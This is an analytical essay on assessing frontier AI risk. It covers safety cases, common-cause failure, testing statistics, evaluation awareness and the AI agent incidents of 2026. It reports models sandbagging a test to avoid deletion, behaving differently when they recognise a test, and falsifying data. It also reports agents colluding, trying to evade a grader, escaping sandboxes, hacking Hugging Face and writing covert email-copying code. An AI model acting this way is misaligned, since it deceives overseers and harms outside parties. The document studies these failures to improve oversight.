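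*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a second approach, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), to AI. STPA starts from the controls that are supposed to prevent harm. Analysts ask how each control could lead to harm by acting when it shouldn't, failing to act, or acting too early or too late. For example, an automatic alarm that pauses a training run could fail to go off during a break-in, or go off only after the model had copied its weights elsewhere. Analysts can identify these failures without knowing why a model would try to get out. STPA can find many hazards without a list of the system's parts, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are.

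Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts to compare two ways of calculating the risk from dangers such as AI-enabled cyberattacks. The first describes scenarios step by step and estimates how likely and how harmful each is. The second sets risk thresholds with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each probability depends on earlier events.

An invented cyberattack shows why the dependence matters. The attack has three stages. Half of all attackers are experts who succeed at each stage 80 per cent of the time, and half are novices who succeed 20 per cent of the time. The average success rate is 50 per cent per stage, so an assessor who treated the stages as independent would expect 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent, of attacks to succeed. The true figure is

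(0.8³ + 0.2³) ÷ 2 = 26%,

because an attacker who gets through the first stage is probably an expert and will probably get through the others. If an AI model made every novice as good as an expert, the figure would rise to 51 per cent.

The arithmetic is easy, but someone has to estimate the 80 and the 20. Jackson and colleagues report that it is hard to get well-calibrated estimates from experts and find no consensus on best practice, even though the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "state of the art" methods. Rough estimates can still help a developer decide which safeguard to improve first, but they can't yet show that the developer meets a strict target. For example, if an assessor puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, nobody can tell whether it is below one in 10,000.

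### Making the case for safety

British regulators often ask for a safety argument instead of a numerical risk estimate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case divides a main claim, such as "this plant can withstand a flood", into smaller claims about walls, pumps and staff, and attaches evidence to each. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended safety cases for all British offshore platforms. Operators of British nuclear plants must also submit safety cases and revise them when making significant changes to a plant.

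The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found that its writers had missed serious dangers because so many people assumed that an aircraft with a long service record must be safe.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early proposal that AI developers should likewise have to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. OpenAI moved towards this after the incidents of 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards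 the attempts that score well. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

The documentation has to cover how the developer trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how the case is reviewed and what can pause a run. A colleague from outside the group that wrote the case looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. Several senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alarm in time, the run pauses automatically. A discovery that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, triggers a plan for pausing every run it affects. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*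 points out that the guidelines cover only this kind of training and not the use of finished models.

These rules would have helped with the Nimrod, whose safety case needed a determined critic. They also demand more than a promise to be careful. But the reviewers all work for the company that wants to finish the run, and a veto offers little protection if using it would end a reviewer's career. In the other industries Behrens and Özcan discuss, a government agency makes the final decision.

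Critics also doubt the evidence that would go into an AI safety case. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's proposal but worries that it relies on enumerating risks. He doesn't think carrying out the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. This is again the problem of not having a complete list of failures, which a safety case can't solve by including an argument that its list is complete.

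A second doubt is whether developers will still be able to monitor their models well. They currently learn a lot from a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. A model is easier to catch cheating if it writes down its plan there. In October 2026 three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed warned that monitoring frontier models was becoming less reliable. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the company's safety case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urge developers to avoid changes that would make models harder still to monitor. OpenAI replied that it had dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The two sides agree more than the dispute suggests,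 since OpenAI also wants an industry-wide commitment to keep models monitorable.

Worse monitoring weakens more of a safety case than the claim about monitoring, because other claims partly depend on it. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, one of four outside groups OpenAI engaged in November, will assess four claims about whether models work against the company. The claims are that training didn't encourage such behaviour, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If the last claim is false, the second and third lose much of their support, because an assessor who can't detect a hidden attempt will record that there wasn't one.

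### Three layers with one weakness

The same worry applies to the safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and practises defence in depth. During training, the company relies mainly on monitoring and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Once employees or customers start using a model, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on controls over what the model can access. OpenAI says that July's break-in at Hugging Face showed why it should not depend on sandboxes alone.

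Suppose three layers each fail once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, all three fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or once in a million demands. Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a stolen administrator's password. This is a common-cause failure. It happens with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The remaining failures are still independent, so the total is

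0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001.

The three layers now fail together about once in 1,000 demands, which is 1,000 times as often as before. Reactor engineers also use this simple model, and they often put the shared fraction between 1 and 10 per cent for identical equipment. The table shows what happens if a developer responds by doubling the number of layers but the shared cause also disables the new ones.

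| Share of failures with a common cause | Three layers fail together | Six layers fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 | Once in 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 0.1% | Once in 91,000 | Once in 100,000 |
| 1% | Once in 9,900 | Once in 10,000 |
| 10% | Once in 1,000 | Once in 1,000 |
| All | Once in 100 | Once in 100 |

In every row after the first, the extra layers add almost no protection. A developer with a 10 per cent shared fraction would gain far more by removing the common cause than by adding a fourth, fifth and sixth safeguard.

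### How far alignment techniques overlap

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare seven techniques for making models behave well to find out how much these safeguards have in common. Three train a model on feedback, which comes from people, another AI system, or a supervisor less capable than the model. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, and the developer uses the results to train a stronger one. Representation engineering adjusts patterns inside the network that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals.

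Dung and Mai then consider seven conditions under which a technique might fail, and judge which techniques each would affect.

| Condition | Techniques prone to fail, out of seven |
|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay the cost of the safe method | 2 |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 |
| Models start to fake good behaviour early in training | 4 |
| AI systems collude with one another | 3 |
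| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave widely | 4 |
| Checking an answer is hardly easier than producing it | 4 |
| Models behave well in training but dangerously in new situations | 6 |

These counts come from the paper's summary table, which leaves three further combinations unclear. The accompanying text gives a slightly worse assessment, in which iterated amplification may also be prone to faked good behaviour and collusion.

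The three feedback techniques are the easiest to add to present-day training, but they share five of the seven weaknesses, so using all three gives much less protection than three techniques with different weaknesses would. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the weaknesses, but companies have little reason to use either, because both would probably produce less capable systems or cost too much. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because each lacks most of the other's weaknesses. Both could still fail if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations, and nobody knows whether developers can combine them in a leading model.

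Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. The two researchers made these judgements by reasoning about the techniques, without an experiment. Techniques that share a weakness may not always fail at the same time. Their table gives no basis for the 10 per cent in the earlier sum, or for any other figure. They also leave out monitoring and sandboxes, which work differently from training and may fail for different reasons. Their results are a good argument against judging safety by the number of layers, but they don't show that defence in depth fails for AI.

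### The wave at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid. The running reactors shut down and the emergency generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high hit the plant, which its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had prepared for a wave of under 6 metres. The water flooded generators, switchboards and batteries. Over the next few days the cores of three reactors melted.

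The Fukushima Daiichi plant had 13 emergency generators, and only one still supplied power after the 2011 tsunami. If each generator failed independently once in 20 attempts, twelve would fail together about once in 4 million billion attempts. But a single tsunami could disable them all together, so the real chance was that of a large enough tsunami. The generator that kept working was air-cooled, so it didn't need the flooded seawater pumps, and it stood on higher ground with working switchgear. It kept two other reactors safe.

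Engineers at the company had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the managers did not act on it. After the accident, regulators in several countries made operators prepare for the loss of every fixed power source. American plants now keep portable pumps and generators where a flood is unlikely to reach them, and can get more from depots in Memphis and Phoenix. The assumption that layers fail independently was therefore false at Fukushima, but measures like these could largely restore their independence.

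Common-cause failure is therefore an old problem, and AI differs largely in how little anyone knows about it. Reactor engineers use decades of equipment records to estimate what fraction of failures share a cause. AI developers have no such records, but they can run experiments that reactor operators can't, because nobody can flood a working plant to see what breaks. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to escape its sandboxes. A developer could run thousands of such attacks against the monitors and the sandbox together and count how often both fail. The count would be useful for the kinds of attack the models tried, but it would be misleading if a model held back its best one.

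Unlike a tsunami, a capable AI system might also search for the one weakness that several layers share. A more capable successor might weaken the monitors, the tests and the sandbox all at once, so developers would have to measure the shared fraction again for each new model. Developers can respond, as security staff do with human intruders, by making some layers independent of what the system knows or says. OpenAI has built one such safeguard. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order by acting through the infrastructure that runs the model, without relying on the research task to shut itself down. Someone still has to notice the trouble and give the order, so the safeguard shares a weakness with the monitors.

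## What tests of AI models can establish

A developer can count how often safeguards fail only by running tests, and the most welcome result, no failures at all, takes some care to interpret. Suppose a model fails in a share *p* of the situations it meets. If the trials are independent, it gets through *n* of them without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. Solving

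(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So after *n* clean trials, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Three hundred clean trials put it below one in 100, and it takes three million to put it below one in a million.

Whether one failure in a million tasks is good enough depends on how much people use the model and how much harm each failure does. At that rate, a model that does 100 million tasks a day could fail 100 times a day. That is tolerable if the failures are wrong dates in emails, but not if they are break-ins at hospitals.

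### Lessons from flight software

Aircraft engineers ran into this problem when computers began to control flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software fails about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester running one copy would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli noted that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

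Repairing faults as they appear doesn't save enough time, because the most common faults appear first and each later one takes longer to find. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

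Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. If a tester starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*).

A thousand clean hours therefore give even odds on the next thousand, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of a million more.

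A good track record with earlier products helps less than people expect. On the same assumption of initial ignorance, a method that has succeeded all *n* times will succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). If a developer's last ten models were all safe, the next would still have a one-in-twelve chance of being unsafe, and even that calculation holds only if the new model is much like the old ones.

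Passengers nevertheless fly in aircraft that rely on software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the one-in-a-billion target for aircraft excludes software faults, and regulators mainly check how carefully the manufacturer wrote and tested the program. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends building critical systems with few interacting components, so that engineers can analyse them mathematically. AI developers can't easily follow that advice, because training, rather than a designer, determines how the parts of a neural network interact.

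But they can run far more tests. Three million ten-minute trials would take 57 years if run one after another, but three weeks if split among a thousand copies of the model. Whether they can run enough trials to check a target of one in a million therefore depends on their budget.

### The assumption that tests resemble use

In their calculations, Littlewood and Strigini explicitly set aside doubts about whether testing represents ordinary use. Testers of flight software can reduce those doubts by feeding it realistic sensor readings, since it should respond to a simulated gust of wind as it would to a real one. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that this approach may not work for advanced AI, because a system that pursues objectives competently might adapt its behaviour to the test.

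Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests show how it would behave in use, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises to

3 ÷ [*n* × (1 − *r*)].

The table shows what this does to three million clean trials.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Trials that count | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
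| 50% | 1,500,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 90% | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99% | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| All | 0 | No limit |

A developer who knew that the model recognised 90 per cent of tests could restore the original limit by running 30 million trials. As with the treacherous turn, extra trials become useless only if the model recognises every trial.

The calculation also assumes that the tests a model fails to recognise are typical of ordinary use. But a test that gives the model an unusual chance to do harm is probably easier to recognise than a routine request, such as tidying a spreadsheet. The unrecognised tests, which are the ones that count, may therefore be those in which the model could have done little harm.

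Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters less when the test looks for an ability and finds it. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, separates tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do. A model that breaks into a computer in a test can break into computers, whether or not it knew it was being tested. A low score is less informative, because the model may have failed on purpose. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, OpenAI's model o3 read a note saying that a high score on a chemistry test would lead to its deletion. The model worked out the right answers and then submitted enough wrong ones to fail.

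Scores can also be too high if a model finds leaked answers, but the effect may be small. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions when several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked together on a web-search test. With the leaks removed, the copies still solved eight of the 11 problems, and the overall score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 per cent.

### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by reading the model's chain of thought and counting how often it mentions a test.

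In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said that his team first saw a model suggest unprompted that it might be being tested in early 2025, in 1 or 2 per cent of cases. Later that year, Apollo and OpenAI compared two versions of an experimental OpenAI model from a single run of reinforcement learning, and found that the rate of this awareness rose from 2 per cent in the early version to 20.6 per cent in the late one.

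| Model | Setting | Runs in which the model wrote that it might be in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Apollo's tests | 1–2% |
| Experimental OpenAI model, early in training | Apollo's tests | 2% |
| The same model, late in training | Apollo's tests | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, at two levels of reasoning effort | 41.1% and 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | 2.8% |
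| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | 9.6% |

The tests differed, so the rows don't form a single trend. But when testers compared an older and a newer model in the same setting, the newer one mentioned tests more often. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 does so significantly more than its predecessors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

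Counting a model's written mentions of being tested can miss most of the cases in which it recognises a test. According to O'Brien, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. O'Brien doesn't say how often the model mistook ordinary use for a test. That rate matters a great deal, because a model that took everything for a test would identify every test correctly and would also behave in ordinary use exactly as it had in testing.

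Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, so Apollo and OpenAI checked whether it did. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed passages about being tested from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had lacked them. Inserting the passages didn't eliminate the misbehaviour and removing them didn't fully restore it. Hobbhahn says his team doesn't fully know why.

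OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises Apollo's three days of testing GPT-6 Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 further runs in which the instructions explained the harm that bad data would cause, which by the 3/*n* rule puts the rate for those instructions below about one in 6,700. But Apollo believes the low rates aren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because the testing time was so short and Astra so often wrote that it might be in a test.

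OpenAI's most striking result has the same weakness. The company gave both models very difficult hacking exercises and planted a tempting but forbidden target. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4 per cent of runs and Astra in none. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of its runs. OpenAI replies in part that this reasoning was largely about whether the exercise was intentionally impossible. The company also built the test after the Hugging Face break-in and did not train Astra on it, which makes the improvement harder to dismiss.

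Suspecting that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. In simulated hacking exercises run by the AI Security Institute, Astra attacked out-of-bounds targets on the internet in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered, correctly, that the environment might be a simulation. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the result exaggerates the danger. However, models from other companies have wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before going out of bounds, so this behaviour could also be dangerous outside tests.

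### Cars that recognised the laboratory

A product that could detect when it was being tested has fooled regulators before. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect a laboratory emissions test, partly from cues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides.

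More laboratory tests would not have revealed Volkswagen's deception. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from three diesel cars, which they had fitted with portable instruments and driven on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens, which emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit, although both models had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before admitting the deception in September 2015. The European Union has since added a road test to its approval of new cars.

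The Volkswagen case is encouraging because regulators made the test resemble real use again by moving it onto the road. A few trips were enough because the cars polluted on nearly every journey. An AI model that misbehaves once in a million tasks would easily pass a similarly short test, even in real use.

It also matters that Volkswagen's engineers designed the deception. They wrote a rule that looked for particular signs of a test, so investigators could find it in the code and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. An AI model learns to recognise tests during training, without anyone writing such a rule. The ability is spread across its weights, and the signs it relies on may change with the next version. Apollo and OpenAI filtered the data for one small training run to remove examples that showed evaluation awareness, but the awareness still rose. Hobbhahn worries that any remedy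 might make the awareness less visible without making it less common.

On the other hand, an AI developer has less reason than Volkswagen to protect the deception, because its model can deceive the developer too. OpenAI and Anthropic publish how often their models recognize that they are being tested, whereas Volkswagen misled regulators when they asked about its cars. AI companies still have a commercial interest in interpreting ambiguous results favorably.

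### Moving the test into ordinary use

The closest equivalent of a road test is to replay real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI models, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had GPT-6 Astra produce that step instead. Another AI model simulated the responses of the software tools. To check the realism, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of records, one genuine and one simulated, and asked it to pick the genuine one. It chose the simulated one 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

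An automatic monitor then graded the results and flagged 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission. It found no case in which either model was following a broader harmful plan. By the 3/*n* rule, the rate of such plans in work of this kind is below about one in 18,000. Excluding the 9.6 per cent of tasks in which Astra showed awareness of being tested raises this limit only to one in 16,000. If Astra actually recognised 80 per cent of the tasks as tests and behaved well in those, the limit would be one in 3,600.

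These limits apply only to plans that the monitor can recognise. If it caught only half of them, every limit would be twice as high. The simulation also replaced just one step of each conversation, so it couldn't reveal a plan that takes many steps. OpenAI warns that its staff's tasks differ from customers'. The simulation does support the narrower claim that Astra misbehaves less than Sol. Among tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags.

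Monitoring a model's work for real customers can establish more. A model that does 100 million tasks a day would complete three million in under 45 minutes, and at least some of its behaviour would be in settings it had no reason to suspect were tests. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's work with software tools. For failures that are fairly common and not too harmful, testing in ordinary use works for AI as it does for cars, with better monitors and larger samples.

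If a failure could kill millions of people, finding it after the model's release would be too late. The developer needs evidence before release, either from tests that the model might recognise as tests or from something other than the model's behaviour.

### Looking inside the model

Developers can put copies of a model in the same situation repeatedly, so they can measure rare effects more precisely than anyone could with a reactor or a pathogen. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of runs when a task looks real, and the developer wants to know whether some detail doubles that rate. Running each version about 23,500 times would give the developer an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling at the usual level of statistical confidence. The developer only has to pay for computing time, while a drug company would struggle to recruit that many patients.

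Testers can also make their tests harder to recognise. Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did little better than chance when asked to tell one set of artificial coding sessions from real ones, though later models may do better. Accurate details can also make a test less believable. Hobbhahn's team once built a test around a model's successor, but the model wrongly denied that a system with that name existed, so the team had to rewrite the story to fit the model's error.

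The most distinctive advantage is that developers can examine and alter a model's internal workings, using methods from a field called mechanistic interpretability. In 2025, Anthropic first used these methods to test a model before release, according to its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. Its researchers looked for patterns of activity that had strengthened during alignment training, found several associated with fake or suspicious content, and suppressed them. According to Hobbhahn, when the researchers suppressed some of these patterns, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Regulators would have needed Volkswagen's secret software to do anything similar.

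Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. The company reports, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that suppressing the patterns led to "modest increases" in some misbehaviour, particularly complying with harmful instructions, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic gives two possible explanations. The model may more readily help with misuse in real life than ordinary tests suggest. Or considering whether a request is a test may be part of how it detects misuse, in which case the suppression removed a useful suspicion that would also be present in ordinary use. Mowshowitz thinks it shouldn't be very difficult to find out which is right. For a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic again found only modest effects on behaviour but called the signs of evaluation awareness a trend worth watching.

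This is evidence that a developer can learn something about a model even when it recognises the test, so the premise may still partly hold. The evidence has gaps, though. Mowshowitz notes that suppression reduced what Opus 4.6 wrote about tests but had much less effect on recognition it didn't write down. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, another LessWrong critique, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It adds that the models grading the tests are largely from the same family as the model being tested, so they may share its blind spots.

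Outside testers often can't repeat such experiments, so Apollo Research (2026) wants them to have access to models' internal workings. Even with full access, researchers have no complete list of the patterns inside a model. A metallurgist who X-rays a reactor weld knows what a crack looks like and can inspect the whole weld. But a researcher who suppresses one pattern and sees no change in behaviour has learned only about that pattern, and another might still carry the information that the model is being tested.

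## AI incidents of 2026 beside accidents in other fields

Testing an AI model can cause harm. In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, hundreds of the agents it was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI and other companies disclosed more incidents over the following months. Sociologists and engineers have studied accidents in dangerous industries for decades. If their theories explain these incidents, the older ways of preventing accidents should help with AI too.

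### Two theories of accidents

Before dawn on 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Back-up pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened, then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Another instrument appeared to show too much water in the reactor, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

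The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have accidents like this however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand, which Perrow called complexity. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another with little time or slack for anyone to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a timetabling mistake rarely becomes a disaster. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A reactor is both complex and tightly coupled, and extra safety devices can make it even more complex.

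A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, was more hopeful. In the 1980s they studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, which had few serious accidents despite being complex and tightly coupled. The researchers credited habits such as treating small mistakes as warnings, training constantly and having several people check the same thing. On a carrier's flight deck, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can stop a landing. The group's explanation became known as high reliability theory.

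The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near misses, although the lack of any accidental nuclear explosion in the United States had seemed to favour high reliability theory. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military base in Minnesota saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the alarm for war instead, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

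Sagan also found that safeguards could create new dangers. The bomber that crashed in Greenland in 1968 had been flying near an American warning radar, partly so that its crew could report whether a loss of contact with the radar meant an attack. If the bomber had hit the radar and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders could have mistaken the accident for the start of a war.

### The breach at Hugging Face

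OpenAI meant to keep its agents in separate sandboxes without internet access. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company had switched off some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full abilities. Most of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit organisation that measures AI capabilities, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the behaviour partly to a fault in the test, whose creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave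 messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in roughly five days. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, though their reasoning showed that they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious.

The agents seem to have been looking for information about the software that scored their work. They believed it would check how they had reached their answers and disqualify any that had cheated, and they were trying to get round that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check.

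Between 11 and 13 July the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the agents to the intrusion only on 20 July, a day after an alert that agents were interfering with its own research systems. Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, said that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure.

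OpenAI had already missed several chances to prevent the attack. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message system and found cases of forbidden internet access. A security alert on 27 June led responders to the cyber tests, but the staff on call advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it, then resumed the cyber tests two days later. The people in charge of incident response still didn't understand why it mattered that agents were communicating with one another.

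Three Mile Island also had a warning. In September 1977 a similar valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and they noticed the problem after about 20 minutes, so the core was not damaged. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors wrote memos asking for clearer instructions, but these never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

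### Other incidents

On 18 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. OpenAI reported this to the government 84 days later. The company disclosed six further incidents on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). A month later it disclosed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

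Other companies had similar problems. Anthropic said in July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, and it disclosed a fourth incident in September. The Associated Press (via SHOOTonline) reported that Meta said in August that one of its models had got onto the internet and hacked another company. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of AI agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

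Not every incident did damage. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. OpenAI thinks the behaviour might come from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions. If so, the training resembles Sagan's examples of safeguards that created new dangers.

### How fast is fast enough

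Under a target called 7-1-7, public health agencies try to detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the authorities within one day and complete the first response measures within another seven. When researchers applied this target to 41 past health emergencies in five countries, only about a quarter met all three parts.

If the Hugging Face incident began with the break-in on 11 July, OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents were involved, two more than the target allows. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next, which met the target for notification. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work using that family of research models, but on 29 July they found another version still running, so OpenAI narrowly missed the target for response. The detection delay is much longer if the count starts earlier.

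| Event | Days until OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
|---|---|
| 26 May: agents get onto the internet through the internal service | 55 |
| 27 June: a security alert leads staff to the cyber tests | 23 |
| 5 July: responders find that agents control an internal service | 15 |
| 11 July: the break-in at Hugging Face begins | 9 |

These earlier dates suggest that OpenAI's problem was more a failure to tell the right people and act than a failure to detect anything. In the Medicare case, detection and notification together took 84 days, while 7-1-7 allows eight.

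A company could meet 7-1-7 in full and still be too slow for AI agents. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so a company that took a week to notice it would have met the detection target days after the attack ended. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors identify concerning activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. At the average rate METR found, the agents could still exchange about 600 messages in that hour.

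Financial regulators already deal with software accidents that happen this fast. In August 2012 faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost the firm more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. American stock exchanges have circuit breakers that stop trading automatically if prices fall too far. AI developers can use similar automatic stops, so speed alone makes AI risk different only in degree. But a fall in share prices is easy to measure, whereas a monitor has to interpret what an AI agent is doing.

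### Investigators who don't need an invitation

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates airline crashes. It is independent of the airlines, the manufacturers and the regulator, so it can criticise all of them. It can compel companies to provide evidence, and it decides how far back to look. Courts can't use its conclusions about the cause in lawsuits for damages, because its purpose is to prevent future accidents.

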